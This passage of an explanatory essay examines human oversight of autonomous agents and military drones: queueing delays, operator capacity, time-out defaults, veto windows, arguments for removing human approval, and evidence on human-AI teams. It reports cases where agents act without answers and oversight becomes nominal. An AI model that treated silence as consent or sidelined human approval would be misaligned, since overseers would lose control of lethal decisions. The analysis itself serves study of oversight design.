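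In another test, they varied how much the assistants valued the time of the colleagues waiting in the meeting room. As this value increased, the number of situations in which an assistant would ask its user rose and then fell. When the value was low, the assistant could safely act alone because its mistakes did little harm. When it was high, the assistant acted alone despite making poor decisions, because it could not risk a slow reply. An agent that simply maximises expected utility may therefore involve people less as delays become more harmful, even if its mistakes become more harmful too.

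### What a queue does to the wait

So far the response rate has been a fixed number. When a team shares one operator, the rate depends on how many questions the whole team asks.

Suppose that the drones' questions arrive at random and that the operator answers them in order, at an average of 120 an hour, with some taking much longer than others. The standard formula for a queue of this kind gives the mean time from question to answer, in minutes, as 60/(120 − n), where n is the number of questions an hour. Ninety questions an hour give a mean of two minutes, the figure in the example above. The other columns apply the take-back rule to the same decision at heavier loads:

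| Questions an hour | Mean time to an answer | Take-back time | Answered before take-back | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 86% | 8.27 |
| 108 | 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 27% | 6.58 |
| 114 | 10 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 8% | 6.16 |
| 180 | No limit: the backlog keeps growing | – | – | – |

When the number of questions rises by a fifth, from 90 to 108 an hour, answers take two and a half times as long, and the time a drone can wait falls from 4 minutes to 1.6. At 114 questions an hour, the operator still keeps up on average, but the drones gain almost nothing by asking because they will usually have decided before the answer comes.

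These waits occur even though the operator has time to spare, because random arrivals bunch together and some questions take longer than others. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the mean wait at 108 questions an hour would be 2.75 minutes instead of 5. The table also assumes that questions stay in the queue after a drone stops waiting for an answer. If drones withdrew those questions, the others would be answered sooner and the take-back times would be somewhat longer. Designers should probably have drones withdraw them so that the operator doesn't spend time on decisions the drones have already made.

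If the agent asks about each of the detector's 180 flags an hour, the operator cannot answer them all, whatever the time limit. A longer limit only makes the unanswered questions wait longer before they lapse.

Each extra question lengthens the average wait for every agent, leaving less time to spare. Suppose six drones each ask 15 questions an hour, 90 in total, and one becomes more cautious and asks 18. The mean time to an answer rises from 2 minutes to about 2.2 for the whole team, so the other five drones' 75 questions spend nearly 17 extra minutes an hour waiting. Only a small part of the added delay falls on the cautious drone's own questions, so it will ask too often if it considers only its own wait. To correct this, a designer could make each drone weigh the delay its question causes the others, as well as the 30 seconds of the operator's time.

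Scerri and colleagues' model treats each decision in isolation. They acknowledge this limitation and point out that a user who is handed many decisions is less likely to answer any one of them promptly.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

The usual measure is fan-out, the number of robots that one person can control at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can run while its user ignores it. If a robot has a neglect time of NT and each interaction takes the operator a time of IT, then:

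fan-out = NT/IT + 1

A search drone that flies for 90 seconds on its own and then needs the operator for 30 seconds has a fan-out of 90/30 + 1 = 4. Four such drones would send 120 questions an hour, the most the operator can answer. But by the queue formula, waits grow without limit as the load approaches 120, so the calculated fan-out is an upper limit and a poor number to plan for. Three drones would send 90 questions an hour, and an answer would take two minutes on average.

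Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots that searched random mazes for ten targets. They calculated fan-out slightly differently, as activity time (how long a robot makes progress after each command) divided by interaction time. Their first attempt to measure neglect time had gone wrong because people stepped in before a robot was in trouble, or didn't trust it with long journeys and gave it only short ones.

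Each of the main tests had eight participants, who competed for cash prizes, since some of the earlier volunteers had collected their pay without trying hard. Every participant had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood recorded how many were active on average:

| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
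| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

With the same controls, people could keep from one to nine robots busy, depending on the robots' abilities, the terrain and the size of the screen. When the simplest robots ran three times as fast, they hit obstacles sooner, and the average number of active robots fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so participants couldn't keep even one moving all the time. A fan-out figure for "an operator" is of little use without a description of the vehicles and the task.

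The formula matched the results fairly well. The participants used the same controls for every type of robot, so the calculated effort of each interaction should have been about the same. This was true on the larger screen, but on the small screen the simplest robots took noticeably more effort than the others. Olsen and Wood conclude that the relationships are more complex than the formula, especially when a person can handle barely one robot. Their simulated robots also never crashed, so the participants may have trusted them more than they would real ones. An active robot is not necessarily doing anything useful, so the figures measure how many robots a person can keep active and are little evidence of the quality of the decisions.

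Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that the original formula gives figures that are too high, because it assumes that the operator attends to each vehicle as soon as it needs help. They add the time a vehicle spends waiting, WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each search drone waited 60 seconds for the operator's attention, its fan-out would fall from 4 to 90/(30 + 60) + 1 = 2.

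A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Most of the participants had military or flying experience, but none had operated drones in service. The participants worked with one of four levels of computer support:

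- a text table of the schedule;
- a graphical timeline;
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested how to avoid them;
- a timeline combined with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

In the first three designs, the operator armed and fired the weapons. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

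The drones waited an average of 264 seconds for operators to notice a problem, compared with 35 seconds for operators to finish with another drone. Total waiting time also included the time operators spent solving problems. Failures to notice accounted for 63% of this total in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. For example, operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a dangerous area. The queue calculation leaves out this kind of delay because it assumes that the operator sees every question as soon as its turn comes.

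When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, their estimates of how many drones one person could supervise in the harder session fell by 36% with the veto design and by up to 67% with the others. The design with warnings and suggestions did worst. Its advice was meant to prevent overload, but it added to the demands on users' attention. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones and were not effectively controlling the four they had.

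With only three people per design, the ranking is uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few participants. The comparison also doesn't fully test veto against confirmation, because operators in the other designs had to arm and fire, which is more work than approving a drone's proposal with a single "yes". The veto design may have kept more of its capacity simply because it removed those steps. Capacity also doesn't measure whether the right shots went ahead, and under a veto the drone fires even if the operator has not looked.

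In the simulation studies that Cummings and Mitchell review, estimates of how many aircraft one person can control range from 1 to 12. More practically, the same review reports that operators perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. The drone operator would reach 70% at 84 questions an hour, and an answer would then take 1.7 minutes on average. The detector produces more than twice that many flags an hour.

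### What should happen when the time runs out?

When nobody answers, an agent can default to acting on its own judgement, doing nothing, or asking someone else. If one operator receives 180 flags an hour, the agent will use this default in at least a third of all cases, so a designer should choose it as carefully as the rule for when to ask.

The safe default depends on which mistake is worse. If p is the chance that an object is a target, acting has the lower expected cost only if:

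p > cost of a wrong act / (cost of a wrong act + cost of failing to act)

The attack drones' penalties are 50 for a wrong attack and 5 for a missed target, so attacking at time-out would be better only if p, the probability that a flag is right, exceeded 91%. Only half of the flags are right. The average penalty per flag would be 25 for attacking and 2.5 for flying on, so the drone should fly on.

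Another example, again with invented numbers, is a missile defence system on a ship. Letting a missile through counts as a loss of 500 units, and wasting an interceptor counts as a loss of 5. The system should then fire at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a missile. If half of its alarms are real, the average loss per alarm is 250 units for doing nothing and 2.5 for firing. A system that did nothing whenever its operator was slow to answer would offer little protection in the few seconds when the ship needed it.

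Firing is still not the safe default for every defensive weapon. If the object might be an airliner, a wrong shot could carry a penalty of 5,000, which would raise the confidence required to fire from 1% back to 91%. At moderate confidence, neither firing nor holding fire would then be a safe default. The designer would have to reduce the uncertainty before the deadline, for example by checking flight plans or asking the operator earlier.

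For an attack, "do nothing" can still leave the drone the option of attacking later, though the target may have moved by then. The drone could record the object's position, keep a camera on it, or continue its search and come back if the operator approves. Circling until it got an answer would be worse for the team. If the drone asked 15 questions an hour and each answer took two minutes, it would spend half its time circling.

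For some decisions, doing nothing also has consequences. When Friday did nothing, its user's colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room. The best choice is then often the easiest step to undo, so an unsure assistant should postpone a meeting by 15 minutes instead of cancelling it.

If an agent acts by default when no answer comes, it treats silence as approval. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment gives a strong reason not to do this, because failing to notice a drone was the main source of delay even though each person supervised only four. A designer could require the operator to acknowledge each question, which would show whether the operator had seen it. Without an acknowledgement, the drone would not treat silence as consent, and could repeat the question or pass it on.

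Asking someone else works if that person has time. Suppose a second operator joins the drone team. If each operator takes half of the 180 flags, the mean time to an answer is two minutes. If both take the next flag from a shared queue, it is about 1.1 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Sending the second operator only the flags that the first failed to answer would be less effective, because those flags would already be old when they arrived.

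Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, describe a way to pass questions around a larger group, which they tried with many drones and a few people. A small program carries each decision from one member of the group to another, following a transfer-of-control strategy, until a human answers or the program decides by itself. A slow reply from one person therefore does not hold up the rest of the team. The method finds whoever is free, but if everyone is overloaded, the program will end up making many of the decisions.

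People can also rule out some defaults in advance. Electric Elves users could forbid their assistants to take particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or to act without asking in the last five minutes before a meeting. The software then avoided earlier steps that might lead to a forbidden one. A similar constraint could let a drone choose its own route if the operator hadn't answered after four minutes, but never let it decide on its own to attack. The drone would have to plan its fuel and position so that it still had a permitted action if the operator never replied.

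## When is there too little time to ask a human?

Asking a person helps only if the answer arrives in time for the agent to use it. When the search drones asked 90 questions an hour, they waited two minutes on average for an answer. That delay hardly matters in a strike that officers plan over several days, but a ship under missile attack may not have two minutes.

### How much time different tasks allow

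If a missile is flying at about the speed of sound, a ship that detects it 10 km away has roughly 30 seconds to identify it, aim and fire, and to fire again if the first shot misses. Automatic air defences react faster than a human operator can, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Militaries have used them for more than 20 years, and the briefing cites an estimate that 89 countries have them.

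A person also needs enough time to improve on the machine's decision. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares missile defence with fast chess. At the time, he wrote, a person and a program playing as a team could beat either one alone. But with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and might introduce errors. Scharre expected that people would need more time to contribute as programs improved, until they added nothing however long they had. Whether there is too little time to ask a human therefore depends on how good the machine is as well as how fast the threat is.

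In cyber defence, the time available to ask a human depends on how fast attackers act. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. This average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour later in 2026 and to a minute by 2028.

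These figures are alarming for organisations that take weeks to install a fix, but they don't yet rule out a human check. A two-minute confirmation takes about 0.1% of a day or 3% of an hour. Only the projected one-minute figure would make it impossible. The figures also measure the time until the first attack seen anywhere, which for most organisations will be an attack on someone else.

A drone that loses its radio link can't ask a human anything until the link returns. At 30 metres a second, it covers the last 600 metres to its target in 20 seconds, but a longer flight wouldn't help while the link is down.

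Planned strikes allow much more time for each decision than the number of strikes suggests. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the US and Israeli attack on Iran that February. An article in War on the Rocks uses another widely cited figure, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, to calculate that there were about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be right if one person made every decision in turn, starting when the war did. If 50 teams shared the work, each would have 72 minutes per strike. According to RUSI, the tempo also depended on data collected over decades, so much of the work was done before the first day.

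The preparation can still be rushed. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that matching sites to a target library took days, compared with weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Officers had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. But people set that deadline, and they could have assigned more reviewers or begun with fewer targets, options a ship's crew doesn't have once a missile is in the air.

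### The argument from speed

The Cipher Brief article on cyber defence makes the general case for removing the human check. It describes a contest as a cycle in which each side observes, works out what is happening, decides and acts. The argument runs as follows:

1. The side that completes this cycle faster has the advantage.
2. Software can shorten the other steps to almost nothing, so the human decision sets the pace.
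3. An opponent may let its machines decide.
4. A side that keeps its human check will then lose.

Speed does win some contests. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (2025), Scharre gives the example of the US advance on Baghdad in 2003. A force that changes the situation faster than its enemy can respond leaves that enemy reacting to what happened six hours ago. However, people made the decisions on both sides in that war, and a one-minute confirmation would barely reduce a six-hour lead. Scharre attributes the advantage to better decisions and good coordination as well as speed.

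A quick decision can also be a bad one. The War on the Rocks article imagines a commander who is a lawful target but is secretly talking to a faction exploring a ceasefire. He is about to move, and nobody knows where. An attack now would kill him and almost certainly end the talks. With a faster system, people would have to make that choice sooner, but it would be just as hard.

Whether the human check sets the pace depends on how long everything else takes. Suppose that confirmation takes one minute:

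| Whole process, with confirmation | Time saved by removing it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 1.02 times |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 2 times |
| 70 seconds | 86% | 7 times |

Confirmation takes up nearly all of the 70-second process, but so little of the 60-minute one that a commander would gain more by speeding up almost any other step. The argument therefore gets stronger as automation shortens the other steps, and there is some evidence that it is doing so. According to another opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cheap drones and automated target identification have cut the time from detection to attack in the war in Ukraine from days to minutes.

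Preparing the evidence better could also save time, while still leaving the decision to a person. If it cut the confirmation from 60 seconds to 20, the 70-second process would take 30 seconds, which is 57% less.

The claim about opponents is harder to test because it concerns what they might do. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions, but faster. Scharre quoted the question in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and sees a danger of an arms race in speed, in which each side automates because it expects the other to. In ChinaTalk's *AI and the Future of War*, he describes a similar idea among some Chinese scholars, a "singularity" in warfare at which combat becomes too fast for people and armies have to hand control to machines. He considers this possible, but in the full interview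 with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he expected any such change to take decades.

An enemy that removes the human check would also suffer from the machine's errors. Scharre warned in a 2016 report that a fault shared by many weapons of one type could make them all attack their own side. Even if an enemy does automate, the conclusion holds only for tasks in which seconds decide the outcome. For example, an enemy's fast interceptors do not shorten the time available to plan a strike on a bridge.

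### Who wants to change the human check

The Cipher Brief's cyber article favours leaving decisions to a person in most military work. But software can now find a flaw and write the fix, and the article argues that having a human review the fix before installation will, in some situations, ensure defeat. It starts with cyber defence mainly because a mistake there compromises a network rather than destroying a building. The distinction is reasonable, although a faulty fix on a hospital's network could also kill people.

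British officials have raised the same question about weapons. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) reports that some of them want human involvement in choosing targets to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that a human must be in the loop, but that forces must be able to remove the human when required, because "our adversaries won't care". He insisted that this was consistent with government policy, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase could mean almost anything, according to Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*.

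Britain has since changed its government, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the new one has "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026) reports that under revised US doctrine the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems, though a Pentagon official maintained that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a senior US special operations officer who urged troops to be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

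Other writers want to keep human oversight but change how it works. The War on the Rocks article accepts that current review methods are too slow for machine-speed decisions. It proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgments humans must keep making, and that AI help with the review. Software could find relevant precedents, warn that an attack might offend an ally, and continuously raise legal, ethical and strategic objections to each proposed target.

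The article acknowledges that software may determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time it saved. It also acknowledges that a checking program trained on the same data as the targeting program might repeat that program's errors, as a second drone with the same detector does.

RUSI likewise recommends faster procedures, including more delegation of authority, with strong safeguards. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* is less compromising and objects to putting speed first. It cites an estimate that AI could enable small army teams to make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. A person could press a button in that time but could hardly examine a picture.

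### What a designer can do when nobody can answer

If a person can't decide during the event, the designer can ask for a decision beforehand. On a US warship, the crew switches on an automatic mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles, as Scharre explained to Rodriguez. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament that Britain has operated air defences within set limits for decades. The crew approves a class of future shots and can restrict it by area, time and type of target.

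Limiting the search area can greatly reduce errors without changing the detector. In the drones' original search area, half of the flags are wrong because other objects outnumber targets by nine to one. Suppose the operator instead restricts the drones to a road that civilians have left, with only 10 other objects for every 100 targets. The detector then flags 90 targets and one other object, so about 1% of its flags are wrong.

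The limit on time matters because the road may not stay empty. If civilians return and there are 300 other objects for every 100 targets, the detector wrongly flags 30 of those other objects, which make up a quarter of everything it flags. A limit on target type is weaker protection because it depends on the detector. An instruction to attack only rocket launchers won't protect a tractor that the detector classifies as a launcher.

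The operator can also limit the number of shots. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do, if it failed, before a person could correct it. A faulty weapon that fires every ten seconds would fire about 12 times in the two minutes it takes to get an answer, and it could continue until it ran out of ammunition. If it needed new approval after three shots, it would stop after the third.

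When the problem is a lost radio link, the operator can choose the target vehicle while the link still works, so that the drone only has to follow it over the last stretch. This works well if the time between choice and impact is short, because nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. Not much is likely to change in 20 seconds, though a bus might pull up beside the vehicle. In 20 minutes, the vehicle could be in a crowded street. The designer should limit how early the drone may lock on, and make it break off if it loses sight of the chosen vehicle, so that it does not pick another.

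Sometimes the agent can take a reversible first step and ask afterwards. Suppose security software suspects that an attacker controls a computer. Disconnecting the computer by mistake counts as a loss of 1, wiping it by mistake as a loss of 100, and letting an attack spread as a loss of 50. By the rule for choosing a default, the software should disconnect the computer if the chance of an attack is above about 2%, but wipe it only if the chance is above 67%. It can therefore disconnect the computer at once and ask a person whether to wipe it. Similarly, a drone can turn away or a ship can change course while somebody checks, whereas a shot can't be undone.

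A veto window appears to keep a person involved in every decision, but it works only if it is long compared with the time an answer takes. With the queue assumed earlier, the share of answers that arrive within the window is:

1 − e^(−window/mean time to an answer)

Suppose that the drone team produces 90 flags an hour, that half of them are wrong, and that the operator judges every flag correctly. Answers take two minutes on average:

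| Veto window | Answers that arrive in time | Wrong attacks an hour that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 15% | 38 of 45 |
| 1 minute | 39% | 27 of 45 |
| 2 minutes | 63% | 17 of 45 |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 4 of 45 |

With a 20-second window, the operator has a formal right to stop every attack but answers too late for 85% of them. Even answering 15% in time is optimistic, because the formula assumes that some answers are very quick. If the operator needs at least 30 seconds to examine any flag, they will answer none in time. To answer 90% within 20 seconds, the operator would have to take less than nine seconds on average.

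An officer with a single screen to watch and no other questions to answer might manage that. But Scharre points out that a supervisor also has to realise that the system is going wrong and work out what to do, and that communications may add a delay. If there is too little time for this, the designer should treat the weapon as fully autonomous and set its limits accordingly.

### What the war in Ukraine has changed

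Jamming is the clearest reason for autonomy in Ukraine because it cuts the operator's link to the drone. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones there can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. According to the Financial Times, one model, the Saker Scout, looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment, and can strike what it finds. This list limits the types of target. Infantry are a particularly difficult type to include because a soldier who is fighting may look the same on camera as one who is trying to surrender.

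Losses among drone operators have added to the pressure. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine reports that Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, has attacked well behind the front, and that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its operators in a week. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and ultimately through full autonomy.

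These two aims affect human control very differently. An operator who moves to a safe city can still approve every attack, so losses are mainly a reason to improve remote control. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while soldiers controlled them from safe places. Losses are a reason for autonomy only where the enemy can break the operator's link to the machine.

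The number of targets has grown as well. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that analyses video from drones and other cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds. The Cipher Brief's article asks at what point human validation becomes a fiction. Checking each asset for 30 seconds would take 100 hours a week, which three people could do. At ten minutes each, it would take 50 people working 40 hours a week. A large army could find that many people, though it would be harder for Ukraine, whose front-line units often have only 50–60% of their authorised strength. The time analysts spend on each target and the share they reject would be better evidence of real checking than the weekly total.

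Some Ukrainian weapons are designed to act without a human approving each action. The Octopus interceptor drone, for example, detects and destroys incoming Russian drones under rules that people set beforehand. The Cipher Brief's article argues that requiring approval for each interception could lead to more deaths during a mass attack. This is plausible, since delay lets attacking drones through, and civil aircraft do not fly in Ukraine's closed airspace. An interceptor there is in much the same position as the search drones on the empty road, except that it also has to avoid Ukraine's own drones.

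Most of the evidence still points to limited autonomy. Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that people controlled most of the war's drones remotely, and The Cipher Brief describes full autonomy as rare. Automation usually handles final guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance. There is less evidence for claims of greater autonomy. A senior British military official said in a lecture that machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine, but the Financial Times report of the remark gives no specific case. The same report says that Russia is thought to use Lancet drones for autonomous strikes, but that the level of human involvement is unclear.

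The cause of an accident in May 2026 is similarly uncertain. Two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, and Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was discussing another theory, in which the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility but autonomously locked on to the Latvian one, possibly because of jamming. If that is right, the drones attacked the correct type of target in the wrong country. A limit on the area where a drone may attack works only if the drone can determine its location, which jamming can prevent.

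### When two fast systems react to each other

Limits on one system may not be enough if an enemy's system responds to everything it does. Suppose each side automatically answers every 10 shots with 12, and each reply takes one second. An exchange that begins with 10 shots would reach more than 2,000 shots per reply after 30 seconds. If a human took a minute to approve each reply, the same escalation would take half an hour, and leaders might have time to stop it. Speed is dangerous here because each side also escalates. If each side answered 10 shots with only 8, the exchange would die out after about ten replies, however fast the machines were.

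Scharre calls the result a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. US regulators concluded that an automated program had started the fall by completing a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-speed trading programs then reacted to the sale and to one another. The falling price of one kind of contract, the e-mini, frightened other buyers and sellers into withdrawing (Defense One, 2015).

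The cause of the crash is still in dispute. In 2015, the US Justice Department charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and independent research points to several factors. Scharre concludes, more cautiously, that automated trading at least made the crash worse. The crash is therefore good evidence that fast programs can amplify a disturbance, but weaker evidence that they can start one by themselves.

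Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly. Small crashes continued, and the breakers tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but each halt gave people time to check what was happening. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a US research centre, proposes similar safeguards for military AI. Scharre doubts that they can work in the same way, because a stock market has a regulator that can stop everyone at once, whereas "battlefields lack these fail-safes" (Foreign Policy, 2018).

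A military can still put a breaker on its own systems. In the example above, suppose one side's system needs a human's approval before any reply of more than 100 shots. It stops after about 13 seconds, and the fighting stops if the other side's machines were only returning fire. But if the enemy really is attacking, the side that paused is hit without firing back. Each side would be safer if both had breakers, but neither can easily check the other's software, and a side that knew exactly when its enemy would pause could exploit the pause.

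Asking the enemy whether an attack is real is no more reliable. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Scharre notes that the Soviets could have used the hotline to Washington but would have learned nothing from a denial, because the United States would have denied a real attack too.

Keeping people in charge of the final decision might not be enough either. Three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history of a flash war that ends in a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China. In their story, neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and the leaders authorise the nuclear strikes themselves.

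## Does a human check reduce errors?

Each hour, the search drones' detector flags 90 of the 100 lawful targets and 90 objects that are not targets. Suppose for now that the operator has time to review all 180 flags and that no attack goes ahead without a yes. A careful operator approves 90% of the right flags and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. A trusting operator approves every right flag but rejects only 20% of the wrong ones. The hourly results are:

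| Who decides | Targets attacked | Targets missed | Other objects attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones alone | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Trusting operator | 90 | 10 | 72 |
| Careful operator | 81 | 19 | 18 |

The careful operator prevents 72 wrong attacks an hour and lets nine more targets escape. The trusting operator prevents only 18 wrong attacks an hour. Both have the same authority, and a human approves every attack in both cases, but 18 wrong attacks an hour still happen with the careful operator and 72 with the trusting one. Neither operator can recover the 10 targets that the detector never flagged.

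Whether the check is worth the extra misses depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the earlier penalties of 50 for a wrong attack and 5 for a missed target, the drones lose 4,550 units an hour alone and 995 with the careful operator. On the ship, the penalties are 500 for letting a missile through and 5 for wasting an interceptor. If the alarms had the same mix, the ship would lose 5,450 units without a check and 9,590 with the same operator checking. The nine real missiles that the operator wrongly dismisses do far more harm than the 72 wasted shots that the operator prevents would have done.

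The mix of flags matters too. On the road that civilians have left, the detector flags 90 targets and only one other object. The careful operator would probably stop the one wrong attack, but would also reject nine real targets. The check lowers the total loss only if:

wrong flags rejected × cost of a wrong attack > right flags rejected × cost of a missed target

On the road, the left side is 0.8 × 50 = 40 and the right side is 9 × 5 = 45, so the check slightly increases the loss, even though a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a miss. The more accurate a detector's flags are, the more accurate an operator has to be for the check to reduce the loss.

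### When the operator makes the same mistakes

An operator will find it harder to reject 80% of the wrong flags than 80% of non-targets in general, because the wrong flags are the objects that the detector misclassified as targets. Suppose 60 of the 90 wrong flags are objects that would also look like launchers to a person viewing the picture, such as tractors under nets, and the other 30 are ordinary sheds and cars. The operator rejects 90% of the ordinary objects but only 10% of the lookalikes. The operator therefore stops 33 wrong attacks, and 57 go ahead.

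An ordinary test of the operator could fail to reveal this. If testers showed the operator all 900 non-targets, of which only 60 are lookalikes, the operator would reject 762 of the 900, or 85%, but the operator rejects only 37% of the detector's wrong flags. Testers should therefore measure how often operators reject those wrong flags.

A human check is independent if what fools the detector does not also make the operator more likely to confirm its mistake. The check is less independent when the operator looks at the same misleading picture as the detector. Even an operator with better evidence than the detector may defer to it because of automation bias.

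### Do people and machines do better together?

A person and an AI working together could in principle outperform either one alone, if each caught the other's errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons in total.

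On average, the human-AI pairs did worse than whichever member was better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. This is a small effect by convention, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The pairs did better than people alone, by 0.64. An organisation that must keep a person in charge can therefore expect AI to help that person, but can't expect the pair to match the AI when the AI is better than the person.

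That last condition matters a lot. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same kind of interface:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

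Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The people judging hotel reviews were about as accurate as guessing, so they had little basis for deciding which suggestions to overrule.

The drone case fits this pattern. In the original search area, half of the detector's flags are right and the careful operator judges 85% of them correctly, so the check reduces errors. On the empty road, about 99% of the flags are right and the same operator would judge about 90% correctly, so the check would add errors.

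The results also varied by type of task. Pairs lost 0.27 when they chose between fixed options, as an operator does with a flag. They gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or a picture, but that gain was not statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, so showing an operator a confidence percentage may not help much.

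In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was positive (0.22), but the estimate is far too uncertain to show that dividing the work is better. Results differed widely across the 106 experiments, and the tasks may not resemble practical uses of AI, so the averages poorly predict how any particular system will perform.

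Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews newer medical studies without pooling them. AI helped doctors to detect cancers and growths in images, but not to diagnose written cases. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez's explanation, which the trial did not test, is that a doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. A drone operator does both kinds of work. Seeing that there is a vehicle under the marker is quick, but establishing that it is a lawful target takes much longer.

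### Selective handover in medical screening

Medical screening offers better evidence on handing only some cases to a human, because doctors eventually learn which patients were ill. Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to clinicians. For each past case, it uses the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It can then find the range of scores in which clinicians were right more often than the AI, as the rule for a fallible operator requires.

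On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems.

These results come from records of clinicians' past decisions, and Google DeepMind called the setting "hypothetical". The records can't show how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI. The method also needs the true answers for many past cases, and a drone unit may never have those answers.

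A similar system for liver scans suggests how radiologists and a model might divide the work. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, the radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Using each where it was stronger reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74–92%.

The strongest evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1–9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

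Sánchez reports that the AI-supported group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and that the reading workload fell by 44%. Finding more cancers is not enough by itself, since some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results:

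| Measure | With AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
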